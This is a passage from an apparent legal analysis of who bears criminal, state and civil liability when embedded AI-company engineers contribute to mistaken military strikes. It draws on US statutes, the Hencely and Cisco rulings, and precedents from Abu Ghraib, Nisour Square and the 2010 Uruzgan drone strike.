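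The judges upheld Ali's trial because he was a foreigner outside the United States and, in their view, lacked the constitutional rights to a grand jury and a civilian jury. Most AI company engineers, unlike Ali, are American. The Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to let courts-martial try American civilians in peacetime, and nobody knows whether it would allow such a trial in a war zone. It is also debatable whether a Gulf headquarters is an area of actual fighting, though missile attacks on it would strengthen the prosecution's argument that it is.

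Article 2(a)(13) of the Uniform Code of Military Justice covers people who violate the law of war and belong to one of the Third Geneva Convention's prisoner-of-war categories, which include civilians authorised to accompany the forces. The identity card that would help an engineer captured by Iran claim prisoner-of-war status could therefore also help an American military prosecutor show that the engineer falls within one of those categories.

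| Law | Engineer at a Gulf headquarters | Engineer in California | Could carelessness be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| War Crimes Act | Covered | Covered | Very unlikely |
| MEJA | Covered, unless a national or resident of the host country | Not covered | Yes, if gross, as involuntary manslaughter |
| Article 2(a)(10) | Possibly covered, with serious constitutional doubt for US citizens | Not covered | Yes, as negligent homicide |

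So the same careless change to a setting could be a federal crime if an employee made it in Bahrain but, in practice, not if they made it in San Francisco. Congress wrote these laws for people who travelled with the troops, but a company can now do much of the work from the United States.

### Who counts as the engineer's superior

Command responsibility makes superiors liable for subordinates' crimes that they failed to prevent or punish. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) summarises the 1977 protocol's test, under which commanders are liable for subordinates' war crimes if they knew or had reason to know of them and did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them. Article 28 of the Rome Statute applies a similar "should have known" standard to military commanders. It makes civilian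 superiors liable only if they knew or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" the crimes, and the crimes concerned activities within their responsibility and control.

Command responsibility is the main doctrine under which international criminal law punishes something like negligence, but it still requires a subordinate's crime. A general who demanded 300 targets a day and never asked about error rates isn't liable under this doctrine if every officer below made honest mistakes. If officers began approving buildings they knew to be homes, the general's failure to ask could become criminal.

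To decide whether the general, the colonel or the company manager is the engineer's superior, the tribunals look for effective control, the practical ability to prevent or punish a crime. More than one person can have it. The company remains the employer, but the colonel can remove the engineer and report a suspected crime. A colonel who also gives the engineer daily tasks, as Ali's squad leader did, probably has effective control over that work.

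A company manager can also have the control over subordinates that superior responsibility requires. The UN tribunal for Rwanda convicted Alfred Musema, who ran a tea factory, partly as the superior of employees who took part in the genocide. The tribunal relied on his power to hire and dismiss them. A Palantir manager has the same power and can usually withdraw the engineer's access to the software too. If the manager learns that the engineer is knowingly helping officers bomb homes and does nothing, Article 28 could apply.

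Distance and secrecy make that unlikely. The manager may lack the clearance to know which targets the engineer worked on. If Anthropic's chief executive did not know whether Claude had played a part in the strike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, a charge based on knowledge would fail. The manager also has no control over the officer, and an executive who can recall the engineer but can't stop the strike is legally the superior of the engineer only.

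Scharf and Bazzy want courts to go further and treat AI systems as "digital subordinates", with developers, operators and procurement officers among their commanders. This reflects the real influence of the people who set thresholds. But command responsibility requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and software can't commit one because it has no intent in law. Courts would have to drop a basic element of the doctrine, which goes beyond the flexible reading of existing law that Scharf and Bazzy describe. An American prosecutor would face a further obstacle because the War Crimes Act contains no rule on command responsibility.

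### Why the state remains responsible

The United States' responsibility in the bakery case is simpler to assess. A state is responsible if the conduct counts as its own and broke an international obligation. This responsibility is not criminal, and nobody has to prove what any individual intended.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules on attribution in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. Courts treat much of their content as customary law, although the Articles aren't a treaty. Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ, including an army, is the state's conduct. An American officer approved the strike, so it is attributable to the United States regardless of who tuned the software. Under the Hague Convention of 1907, which binds the United States, a warring state is responsible for "all acts" of its armed forces.

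The engineer's status matters only if the state is to be held responsible for the engineer's own conduct. Article 5 covers people whom the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, and it fits the engineer poorly because US rules reserve authority over the use of force for government personnel. Article 8 fits better because it covers private people who in fact act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control. The colonel asked for the lower threshold, so the change is probably attributable to the United States even though a Palantir employee entered it. The Congressional Research Service's *Private Security Contractors in Iraq and Afghanistan* (2009), a report for Congress, likewise states that contractors' conduct may be attributable to the United States.

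It would be difficult to attribute the fire order to the United States if the engineer sent it alone at night, against instructions, because no law would have empowered the engineer to send it and nobody would have asked for it. The United States could still be responsible for its own failure, because its officers would have left a contractor alone with a console that could fire artillery.

Some countries avoid the problem by using reservists. While on duty, reservists are soldiers and Article 4 covers what they do. Scharf and Bazzy report that Avi Hasson, who heads an Israeli technology organisation, said reservists from companies such as Meta, Google and Microsoft did much to advance the Israeli military's AI.

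Switzerland and the Red Cross led the work on the Montreux Document of 2008, which restates how existing law applies to private military and security companies. It isn't binding, but the United States was among the seventeen states that first endorsed it. Its definition of military services includes maintaining and operating weapons systems, so it plausibly covers some of Palantir's work even though its drafters had armed guards in mind.

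Under the document, a state keeps its obligations when it hires a company. It must not contract out tasks that the law of war assigns to state agents, such as running a prisoner-of-war camp. It must do what it can to make the company's staff respect the law of war, and must investigate and prosecute serious crimes. The section on attribution follows the same logic as Articles 4, 5 and 8. A contract doesn't by itself make the state responsible for everything the company does. Company directors can be liable as superiors if they have effective control, but a contract alone doesn't make them liable.

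Whether the United States breached its obligations depends largely on whether it took feasible precautions. If it had tested the new threshold, told officers the error rate and given them time to check, the bakery's destruction might be a lawful mistake. But the threshold was untested and officers had forty seconds, so that defence is weak unless the situation was urgent. If the defence fails, the United States would owe reparation to Iran under international law, although this would not give the families a claim of their own.

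### Does AI create a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 when writing about machines that learn. According to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), the worry in the debate on military software is that people and AI systems share decisions in a way that obscures who is responsible. Bechrakis, in *Code of War*, argues that AI spreads a targeting decision across designers, data suppliers and soldiers, while criminal courts look for one person with control and intent.

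The bakery strike fits this description. The people who trained the vision model had never heard of the town, and the engineer changed a number on request. The colonel asked for more targets but chose none, and the officer trusted a list that had been right most of the time. Each person's actions look ordinary, yet the strike killed fourteen people. If the model has changed since then, as Scharf and Bazzy warn, investigators may be unable to reconstruct why the bakery ranked sixth.

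Yet the officer and the colonel had a duty to verify the target, whether or not they understood the model. The colonel could have asked how many of the new buildings were listed wrongly, and had someone check fifty of them by hand before using the list. The officer could have looked for people in the flats. An opaque model makes these checks more important, and a commander who can't find out how often a tool is wrong has a good reason not to rely on it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have affirmed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on using weapons systems, because accountability can't be transferred to machines.

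Mistakes spread across many people also predate AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because intelligence staff had located a Yugoslav arms agency at the wrong address and the databases meant to catch such errors were out of date. No court convicted anyone. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six, and the United States paid $4.5 million to the victims and their families and later $28 million for the building. Bechrakis concedes that international criminal law needs to be applied more precisely, not reformed wholesale. That seems right for commanders and states, whose existing duties cover most of what went wrong at the bakery.

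Existing criminal law has gaps for company staff, although AI didn't create them. MEJA doesn't cover an engineer who carelessly tunes a list from California, because it requires presence abroad, and the War Crimes Act is very unlikely to cover carelessness. Article 28 doesn't cover a civilian executive who should have asked questions but didn't. Legislators could close the first gap by extending MEJA to people who support operations abroad from home. Making every bad threshold a crime would be a mistake, because it would give engineers a strong reason to hide errors they could otherwise report and fix.

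Prosecutions can also fail where the law already covers the conduct. No American prosecutor can bring a War Crimes Act case unless one of the Justice Department's most senior officials certifies in writing that it is in the public interest, and no court can review that decision. The department brought its first charges under the 1996 Act in December 2023, against four Russian-affiliated soldiers. Presidents can also pardon people who are convicted, as President Trump did with the Blackwater guards found guilty over the 2007 killings in Baghdad's Nisour Square. Advocacy groups have warned Microsoft and Google's leadership of possible liability over their work for Israel, as the Abolitionist Law Center has publicised, but such letters do not start a prosecution.

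Embedded employees could improve the evidence. A record of who asked for the lower threshold, who made the change, which version of the model was running and what the officer saw would show whether the bakery strike was an honest mistake, negligence or something worse. The engineer is well placed to keep that record, but the military and the company would both have reasons not to release it.

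## Whether injured people can sue the company

People hurt in a mistaken strike can bring a civil suit without a prosecutor's permission, and in a negligence case they have to prove only carelessness. A suit can also force a company to hand over records, such as who lowered a threshold and why. But in the United States, several doctrines can end a case before anyone sees those records. Two U.S. Supreme Court rulings in 2026 changed the most important of these doctrines. In April, *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* made it easier to sue wartime contractors for negligence. In June, *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* removed the legal basis that foreign victims of torture and similar abuses had used to sue since 1980.

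### How contractors came to share the government's protection

Nobody can sue the US government without its consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act gives that consent for many injuries caused by federal employees, but not for claims "arising out of the combatant activities" of the armed forces in time of war. So if US forces bomb a family's home by mistake, the family has no negligence claim against the United States. Injured soldiers don't have one either. *When You Are Injured on Active Duty* (Wright, 2026) advises them that they may be able to sue a contractor instead.

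The Act doesn't cover contractors, whose defences come from court decisions. In *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction* (1940), a company building dikes on the Missouri River for the government had washed away some landowners' property. The Supreme Court held that a contractor isn't liable for doing what the government validly authorised.

*Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) applied similar reasoning to military equipment. After a Marine helicopter pilot drowned following a training crash, his father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inward. The government's contract required a hatch that opened outward, so the company couldn't meet both the contract and the safety standard the father sought under state law. The Court held that federal law displaces such a claim if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them,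 and the supplier warned the government of dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

The Court contrasted the helicopter with an air conditioner. If the government specifies only how much cooling it wants, the manufacturer can add a safety feature that state law requires and still fulfil the contract, so state law applies.

Lower courts later went much further. In *Saleh v. Titan* (2009), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., dismissed a suit by Iraqis over abuse at Abu Ghraib prison. It held that federal law displaces any injury claim against a contractor "integrated into combatant activities over which the military retains command authority". Under this rule, called battlefield preemption, victims lost even if nobody in the military had authorised what the contractor did. The Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for Virginia, the Carolinas and two neighbouring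 states, adopted the rule in 2014. The rule would have given an AI company a good defence for nearly anything its engineers did inside a wartime headquarters.

### The bombing at Bagram

In November 2016 Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative wearing a suicide vest, walked towards a Veterans Day race at Bagram Airfield, the largest American base in Afghanistan. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old Army specialist, tried to question him, and Nayeb set off the bomb. It killed five people and wounded seventeen. Hencely survived with a fractured skull and permanent brain injuries.

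Nayeb worked on the base for a subcontractor of Fluor, a logistics company. The Army had told its contractors to hire as many Afghans as possible, and it had cleared Nayeb for work despite knowing about his past with the Taliban. But it required Fluor to keep workers like him in constant view whenever they left their work sites. Army investigators found that Fluor had let Nayeb borrow tools he didn't need, which he used to build the bomb. On the day of the attack, Fluor relied on a sign-out system that another Afghan employee ran, instead of escorting Nayeb off the base, and he went undetected for nearly an hour.

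Hencely sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law, and the lower courts dismissed the suit under battlefield preemption. On 22 April 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed, six to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that federal law displaces a state claim only if the government ordered or authorised the conduct, or if the conduct can fairly count as the military's own. The Army had required Fluor to hire Afghans, but it hadn't told Fluor to leave Nayeb alone with bomb-making tools. Fluor could have obeyed both the Army and South Carolina law by supervising him properly.

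Working in a war zone under military command therefore no longer protects a contractor on that basis alone. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) notes that the ruling also displaced the versions of battlefield preemption used in the D.C. and Third Circuits. Hencely hasn't won any money yet. The justices assumed that the Army had not authorised Fluor's conduct and sent the case back to the lower court.

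Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissented. Alito argued that the Constitution gives power over war to the federal government alone, so state law should not be used to judge how an American base in a war zone is run. Fluor has said it will use an "empty chair" defence, blaming the Army, which is immune and so won't be in court. To judge that defence, a jury may have to decide whether the Army was right to let a former Taliban member onto the base. Lawyers could question commanders under oath, and contractors in later wars might consider how a jury could judge an order years later when deciding whether to follow it.

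Alito's objection is stronger for targeting than it was for Bagram, where Fluor's duty to escort Nayeb was easy to separate from the Army's decision to hire Afghans. When an engineer's setting and an officer's approval both contribute to a strike, a jury can hardly assess one without assessing the other. Thomas answered that Congress can protect contractors if it wants to, as it has for those in the atomic weapons testing programme. He also pointed out that the Pentagon warned contractors in 2008 not to expect the government's immunity to cover their own negligence.

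### The rise and fall of the CACI verdict

In 2008, three Iraqis who had been prisoners at Abu Ghraib sued CACI, which had supplied civilian interrogators there. They sued under state injury law and the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets federal courts hear foreigners' suits over torts "in violation of the law of nations". They later dropped the state claims, which battlefield preemption had by then made very hard to win.

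The first trial, in April 2024, ended without a verdict. In November 2024 a second jury found CACI liable for conspiring with soldiers to commit torture and cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment. It awarded each man $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, for a total of $42 million. No other suit by victims of American torture after 11 September 2001 had reached trial, according to *Following Radical Supreme Court Ruling, Appeals Court Strikes Down Historic Verdict* (2026), a statement by the Center for Constitutional Rights, which represented the men. On 12 March 2026 the Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict by two votes to one in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* (2026).

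The verdict stood until the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Cisco*. The plaintiffs in that case practise Falun Gong, a religious movement that China persecutes. They alleged that Cisco had built a surveillance system to help the Chinese authorities find believers, whom officials then tortured, and that its engineers in California kept supporting and upgrading it. On 23 June the court held that judges may not create new rights to sue under the Alien Tort Statute, because that is Congress's job and such suits interfere with foreign policy. It left in place only claims for the three wrongs recognised in the eighteenth century: piracy, violating safe conducts and infringing the rights of ambassadors.

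The Iraqis' lawyers made a last attempt to fit their claims into the first of these. They argued that CACI had resembled a pirate because it pursued profit through cruelty, without any government's authority, in a place beyond any foreign government's control. The Fourth Circuit itself had called CACI's side "modern-day pirates" in March, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) points out. But on 28 August it reversed the verdict and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case. The dismissal is "without prejudice", so the men could in theory file a different claim, but the time limits for events from 2003 have almost certainly run out.

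The reversal matters for AI companies because some lawyers had seen the March ruling as a threat to them. *The Dual-Use AI Boom*, an analysis of legal risks in national-security AI, raised the possibility of similar conspiracy claims over AI-driven targeting. Since August, a foreign victim can't use the Alien Tort Statute to sue an AI company for helping American forces commit war crimes, however much its engineers knew. The Torture Victim Protection Act doesn't allow such a suit either. It covers torture under the authority of a foreign nation, and *Cisco* held that it doesn't reach people who merely aid the torturer.

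### Why soldiers now have the better claim

Hencely's claim rests on ordinary negligence law, and Thomas's reasoning does not depend on the victim's nationality, so an Iranian family could in principle make the same claim. The plaintiffs in *Cisco* are already arguing that the trial court can hear their state-law claims, so judges may soon clarify which claims foreigners can still bring.

Soldiers and foreign civilians tend to suffer different kinds of harm. Contractors have often injured soldiers by doing support work badly, which the military rarely intends. Foreign civilians are more likely to die in an attack that an officer deliberately approved. That approval looks like the military's own decision, even if the officer relied on a contractor's mistake.

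In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Relatives sued the government and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the appeals court for the western states rejected both sets of claims, reasoning that armed forces in combat owe no duty of reasonable care to the people they direct force against. *Hencely* may have weakened the ruling's protection for the companies, but judges in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, would still have to start from *Koohi*.

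### Three suits against an AI company

Suppose an AI company's vision model labels vehicles in drone video. It mislabels an American supply truck as a rocket launcher, and an officer approves a strike that wounds the sergeant driving the truck and kills a shopkeeper beside the road. The sergeant and the shopkeeper's family sue the company. No court has decided such a case, so the outcomes below are inferences from the rulings above.

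**The engineer followed a specification.** The military's written specification requires the company to display every vehicle that the model labels a launcher with at least 60 per cent confidence. The engineer warns officers in writing that three in ten of these labels will be wrong, then enters the setting. This is close to the helicopter hatch in Boyle, because the government chose a precise feature, the company supplied it, and the officers knew the danger. The company should defeat both claims.

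Few AI contracts are likely to contain such exact specifications. A contract for a tool that "reliably identifies launchers" states a result, much like the order for an air conditioner. *The Dual-Use AI Boom* argues that AI fits all three of Boyle's conditions poorly because specifications describe what a system should achieve, the system meets them only with some probability, and the supplier usually understands its failures better than the customer does. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* said contractors will now have to show a close link between the conduct at issue and a specific federal policy.

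An embedded engineer can help the company fill that gap, because officers work out with the engineer the details that the contract leaves open. A logged message in which a colonel asks for 60 per cent would be good evidence that the military made the choice. The sergeant's lawyer could reply that only a contracting officer can change the contract, so the colonel's request did not validly authorize the setting. The company would probably win that argument if the contract already allowed officers to choose settings. Otherwise, the outcome is uncertain.

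**The engineer departed from instructions.** This time the military has set the threshold at 80 per cent and requires a test before any change. Analysts complain that the list is missing launchers, so the engineer lowers the threshold to 60 without testing the change or telling an officer. The truck, which scores 65, then appears on the list.

The sergeant's claim should survive preemption for the same reason that Hencely's did. It challenges the engineer's change, which the military had forbidden, although the company will say that the officer's order caused the injury. The sergeant would still have to prove that the change was careless and that the officer wouldn't have attacked the truck without it. The company would use the empty-chair defence and argue that the officer should have checked. If a jury blamed both, South Carolina's rules could make the company pay all of the compensation,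 as Alito said they could for Fluor, because the government is immune.

The family's position on preemption should be the same, since the military didn't authorise the change in their case either. But the company could also argue, citing *Koohi*, that nobody in combat owed the shopkeeper reasonable care. The family could answer that the engineer wasn't in combat and that the officer never meant to attack the shopkeeper. A court might accept that, but it would be going further than *Hencely* did.

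In the third suit, the threshold is the one the military ordered. But a week before the strike, a safety researcher at the company notices in the logs that the model confuses this kind of supply truck with a launcher, and tells nobody outside the team.

If the contract requires the company to report faults, its silence breaches the government's instructions and the case resembles Hencely's. If the contract says nothing about reporting, preemption still seems unlikely, because the company could have warned the military without breaking any promise to it. The sergeant would then need to show that state law required a warning. Many states expect suppliers to warn customers about dangers in their products, and some hold people liable if they take on a protective task and do it carelessly. Here a lawyer would probably quote OpenAI's public description of its cleared staff as "additional assurance",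 although that promise concerned misuse, not mistaken labels.

The silence could also deprive the company of a defence. Boyle protects a supplier only if it warns the government of dangers that the supplier knows about and the government doesn't. So the company in the first suit could lose its protection, even though it followed its specification perfectly, because a researcher saw the fault in a log and the government wasn't told. If officers already knew about the fault and kept using the model, the decision to run the risk would be theirs, and the company would keep its defence.

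None of the plaintiffs could easily sue for breach of the military's contract instead. Hencely, a soldier, also tried this, but the Fourth Circuit held in 2024 (*Hencely v. Fluor Corp*) that he had no right to enforce Fluor's contract with the government.

### Getting the evidence into court

Even a good claim needs evidence, and both Hencely and the Iraqis had unusually strong evidence from official investigations. Army investigators had found Fluor mainly responsible for the bombing. For Abu Ghraib, investigators led by two generals had interviewed more than 200 people and collected over 9,000 documents, and the jury heard parts of their reports. In March the Fourth Circuit rejected CACI's objection that the reports relied on hearsay, because the rules of evidence generally allow findings from official investigations.

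The sergeant might get a similar investigation, since armies look into their own casualties. The shopkeeper's family might never learn that the officer used an AI model, let alone which company's. They would need enough facts for a plausible complaint before they could demand the company's logs. Plaintiffs who already know whom to sue may find it easier to get documents. The law firm Freshfields expects more cases to reach discovery, when each side has to produce documents, because courts will need evidence to decide whether the government directed the contractor.

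The government can then withhold evidence under the state secrets privilege. In the CACI trial, interrogators testified by telephone under false names, and the Fourth Circuit found that the company had still been able to defend itself. But the same court has dismissed suits against the CIA because almost any possible defence would have exposed secrets. A targeting case could easily be dismissed for the same reason. The sensor that filmed the truck, the model's error rate and the reason for the strike would be central to the trial, and all could be classified. An AI company might ask for dismissal on the ground that it couldn't defend itself without that evidence. When the Supreme Court decided Hencely's case, the government had not ruled out invoking the privilege.

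Judges may also refuse to hear a case under the political question doctrine, which leaves some decisions to Congress and the president. The Fourth Circuit may dismiss a case if the military directly controlled the contractor or if a ruling would mean questioning sensitive military judgments. It considers actual as well as formal control. In earlier rulings on CACI, it made an exception for conduct that violates criminal law or settled international law. That exception covers torture but usually not a careless change to a threshold. The doctrine could therefore protect an AI company that makes an honest mistake better than it protected CACI.

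The sergeant's safest complaint would be a narrow one about whether the engineer tested the new threshold, which is a technical question that a jury can answer. A company seeking dismissal has every reason to keep raising whether the officer should have taken another minute before firing, because that is a military judgment.

Finally, the court has to decide whose law applies. South Carolina normally uses the law of the place where the injury happened, which for Hencely could have meant Afghan law as of 2016. Alito noted that Afghanistan's civil code covers causation in a single sentence. Thomas replied that American courts have long applied foreign law and that both sides in Hencely's case had relied on South Carolina's. The shopkeeper's family couldn't count on the company agreeing to that. If the strike took place in Iran, the company might well ask for Iranian law, and the family would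 need experts to explain its rules on negligence, shared fault and damages.

### What the rules reward

CACI also argued that the Army had borrowed its interrogators and was therefore legally responsible for them. The contract and organisation charts supported this by putting the interrogators under military command. But the jury heard that CACI's site manager checked the interrogators' qualifications, watched some of them at work, and sometimes read their plans and reports. He testified that he would have stopped an interrogation if he had seen physical abuse. In March the Fourth Circuit treated this as evidence that CACI had kept control of its staff and so could be liable for them.

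The August ruling vacated that opinion, so it is not binding, but a company lawyer would still take note of it. An outsider would want a manager at a place like Abu Ghraib to have the power to stop abuse, yet in court the manager's role counted against the company. An AI company that lets its safety researchers pause a tool or overrule a setting would create similar evidence. If its engineers only enter the settings that officers request, the company can say that the military made every choice.

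Close military direction doesn't protect a company completely. After *Hencely*, the company must show that the military ordered or authorised the specific conduct that caused the harm. It isn't enough to say that its engineers worked under a colonel. An engineer who warns officers in writing and then follows their instructions also gives the company a better defence than one who obeys without comment.

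The researcher who looks for faults is a harder case for the company, because the company then knows about every danger the researcher finds and must report it. If nobody reads the logs, the company has less to report, although a plaintiff could still argue that a careful company would have read them. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company to limit what its safety staff review, or to keep them away from targeting altogether.

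The contract could remove much of this incentive. If the military required the company to review the logs and report faults within a set time, for example a day, the review would be work that the government had ordered. The company would have a good defence if it reported a fault promptly and officers carried on regardless, but would be exposed to liability if it didn't report the fault. OpenAI's agreement may already contain such a duty in its redacted section on system oversight.

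## How oversight failed with earlier wartime contractors

The United States has given company employees sensitive wartime jobs before, and after the worst outcomes, official inquiries established who should have supervised them and why nobody did. The interrogators at Abu Ghraib prison and the armed guards in Baghdad did work very unlike an AI engineer's, but they answered to a similarly complicated mix of employers and customers. Contract analysts who watched drone video for special operations forces are a closer precedent. In 2010 one of them questioned whether a convoy was attacking American troops. More than an hour and a half later, helicopters destroyed the convoy and killed Afghan civilians.

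### Interrogators hired on a computer contract

In 2003 the US Army in Iraq was short of interrogators, so it ordered them from CACI through an agreement for information technology services. The Department of the Interior managed the agreement from an office in Arizona. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, found that neither the Defense Department nor Interior had carried out its responsibilities properly, and that CACI had taken over some of the government's work in placing the orders.

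Several people shared the job of supervising CACI's interrogators at Abu Ghraib. The Interior Department had a contracting officer in Arizona, the Army had a contract representative in Iraq who did not work at the prison, military intelligence officers ran the interrogations, and CACI had a site manager. Major General George Fay, who investigated the intelligence staff in 2004, found no credible oversight of the contract at the prison. The officers there had little idea how to manage contractors, and an organisation chart placed soldiers under a CACI employee.

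The soldiers' own chain of command was no clearer. Major General Antonio Taguba, who investigated the military police, found that a November 2003 order had put an intelligence commander in charge of the prison while the guards belonged to a separate brigade. The two commanders disagreed about what this meant. Taguba's team saw civilian contractors wandering through the detainee area unsupervised. Taguba also concluded that one CACI interrogator knew the instructions he gave military police amounted to physical abuse.

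Between October and December 2003, CACI interrogators and soldiers subjected detainees to sexual assault, dog attacks and prolonged stress positions, according to Just Security's *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case*. Joseph Darby, a young military policeman, found photographs of the abuse on discs another soldier had given him and passed them to Army criminal investigators in January 2004. He had no part in overseeing interrogations or contractors, and nobody responsible for the contract exposed the abuse.

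Courts-martial convicted eleven soldiers, but the Justice Department charged no CACI employee. Three former detainees won a civil verdict against the company. The Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict in March 2026 but reversed it that August, after the Supreme Court's *Cisco* ruling. The Army kept hiring interrogators through CACI under a new contract that it managed itself.

### Blackwater and Nisour Square

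Blackwater guarded American diplomats in Iraq for the State Department. The embassy's security office supervised the Blackwater guards. Military commanders were responsible for security on the streets where the guards worked but couldn't give them orders.

On 16 September 2007, after a car bomb exploded near a meeting that an American official was attending, a Blackwater team in four armoured vehicles drove to Nisour Square, a busy Baghdad junction. Its leader had disregarded an order from Blackwater's command. The guards stopped the traffic and fired into it with machine guns and grenade launchers. Iraqi authorities counted 17 dead, and American prosecutors later charged the guards over 14 of the deaths. The guards said they had been attacked, but US soldiers who reached the square soon afterwards found no sign of an attack.

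The embassy had plenty of warning. A congressional committee counted 195 shootings since 2005 in Blackwater's incident reports. The guards had fired first in more than 80 per cent of them, although their contract allowed only defensive force. About two weeks before the killings, a State Department investigator named Jean Richter wrote to superiors in Washington that the officials managing the contractors had become subservient to them. By Richter's account, a Blackwater manager had threatened to kill him, and the embassy had taken the company's side and told the investigators to leave.

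The embassy had reason to be pleased with Blackwater, since no diplomat had died under its protection. The guards' aggressive driving and early shooting made diplomats safer but endangered Iraqi motorists, who had no say in whether the company kept its contract. The State Department renewed the contract in 2008. It also began sending its own agents with the convoys and put cameras in the vehicles.

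It took years to establish which law applied. An order by the American occupation authority had exempted contractors from Iraqi courts, and a court-martial was doubtful because the guards worked for the State Department. Prosecutors used MEJA, but the guards argued that it didn't cover them because protecting diplomats did not support the Pentagon's mission. The case nearly collapsed in 2009, when a judge threw out the charges because prosecutors had relied on statements the guards gave to embassy investigators, who had promised not to use them in a prosecution. The courts later rejected the guards' argument about MEJA.

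An appeals court revived the case in 2011. In 2014 a jury convicted one guard of murder and three of manslaughter. The appeals court ordered a new trial for the guard convicted of murder, and another jury convicted him in 2018. President Trump pardoned all four in December 2020, thirteen years after the killings.

### The video analysts at Hurlburt Field

Armed guards attracted scrutiny, but companies that analysed military video went almost unnoticed until 2015, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The private firms tracking terror targets at heart of US drone wars* (2015). The Bureau's longer account, *Reaping the rewards* (2015), draws on contracts, procurement records and interviews with a dozen military insiders. In 2007 the defence company SAIC won a contract with Air Force Special Operations Command for work that included "intelligence support to direct combat operations".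 SAIC had 202 staff embedded there, and their functions included "direct support to targeting", which in military usage can mean following people and vehicles as well as preparing strikes.

Many of these analysts worked at Hurlburt Field, an air base in Florida, in teams of three or four. One person watched live drone video, another compared it with maps and other data, and a "screener" decided which observations to type into a chat channel the drone's crew could read. One contract analyst, whom the Bureau calls John, said a crew would interpret anything a screener wrote "in the most hostile way", and that it was hard to take a remark back. If a screener reports a possible rifle and then decides it was a spade, the pilot may already have spent ten minutes believing the man was armed.

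The analysts had no formal power over strikes. *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations* (Los Angeles Times, 2011) cites an Air Force spokesman as saying that someone in uniform had to review any contractor's analysis that contributed to a targeting decision. MacAulay-Brown, which took over SAIC's contract in 2011, could not let its staff command or supervise military personnel. But airmen tended to move to another post just as they became good at the job, while contractors stayed. One analyst told the Bureau that experienced contractors often acted as an officer's "right-hand man".

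Charles Blanchard, the Air Force's chief lawyer from 2009 to 2013, was comfortable with some contractors among the analysts because so many people usually watched each target. He was less comfortable with a contractor telling a commander where a target was, unless the commander could see it too. Roughly one in ten of the people processing the Air Force's video was a civilian in 2015. Laura Dickinson, a law professor who studies military contracting, worried that if that share grew a lot, the ban on contractors making targeting decisions could become meaningless.

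### What the screeners reported in Uruzgan

Blanchard's many pairs of eyes did not prevent the strike of 21 February 2010. At about 3 a.m., a twelve-man US Special Forces team landed with about fifty Afghan soldiers and police at Khod, a village in Uruzgan province, to search for a bomb factory. Intercepted radio talk suggested that the Taliban were gathering to attack. Shortly before 5 a.m., the crew of an American gunship spotted vehicles to the north.

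The vehicles were carrying more than thirty civilians. Most were Hazaras, an ethnic group the Taliban had long persecuted, and were travelling together in the dark for safety. The team's air controller, who directed aircraft by radio, immediately called the vehicles "bad" and said the troops would have to work on finding enough evidence to attack them. A Predator drone took over watching the vehicles.

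Information from the drone's camera reached the troops in stages. The primary screener at Hurlburt that night was an SAIC employee. She oversaw six enlisted analysts, one of them her husband, and condensed their observations and her own into chat messages. The drone's crew, at a base in Nevada, read the messages and decided what to tell the controller by radio. The controller then briefed the Army captain who commanded the ground force. The screener could not speak to the captain, and she didn't know what the crew was telling the controller.

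In *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, on Geographical Imaginations, the geographer Derek Gregory reconstructed the exchanges from the Army's investigation file. At 5.36 the screeners reported at least one child near a vehicle, and two minutes later they reported two. The drone's camera operator swore and asked where. The pilot complained that the screeners were quick to see children but slow to see rifles, then told the controller about "two possible children". None of the chat messages that a sergeant later read to investigators contained the word "possible", although the sergeant insisted that all the reports before the strike had been tentative.

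Two hours later the controller asked whether the children were teenagers or toddlers. The crew answered "early teens" without consulting the screeners, who then agreed on "adolescents". The controller replied that a twelve-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. The SAIC analyst told investigators that the children had looked between seven and thirteen.

Holder (2021) points out in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* that the situation on the ground hadn't changed during that conversation, only the words used to describe it. Holder argues that the crew and the controller had settled on a strike early and spent the next hours making it fit the rules of engagement. They treated a rifle as progress toward the strike and a child as an obstacle to it, and never seriously asked who was in the vehicles. Holder accepts that a single case can't show how common this is, but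 the transcript supports the argument well for this case.

The screeners' most important warning was about the vehicles' direction. After two fighter jets flew over, the vehicles turned west, away from the usual route to Khod. The crew suspected that they were circling to attack from the side. At about 7.10 the SAIC analyst checked their course on a digital map, discussed it with a colleague, and wrote that the vehicles seemed to be "evading the area". She then wrote that they were too far from the American troops to be flanking them. The crew's intelligence coordinator replied that the jets had frightened the people in the vehicles, and nobody passed her assessment to the controller. The pilot later said that assuming an attack had been the conservative choice because it protected the Americans on the ground.

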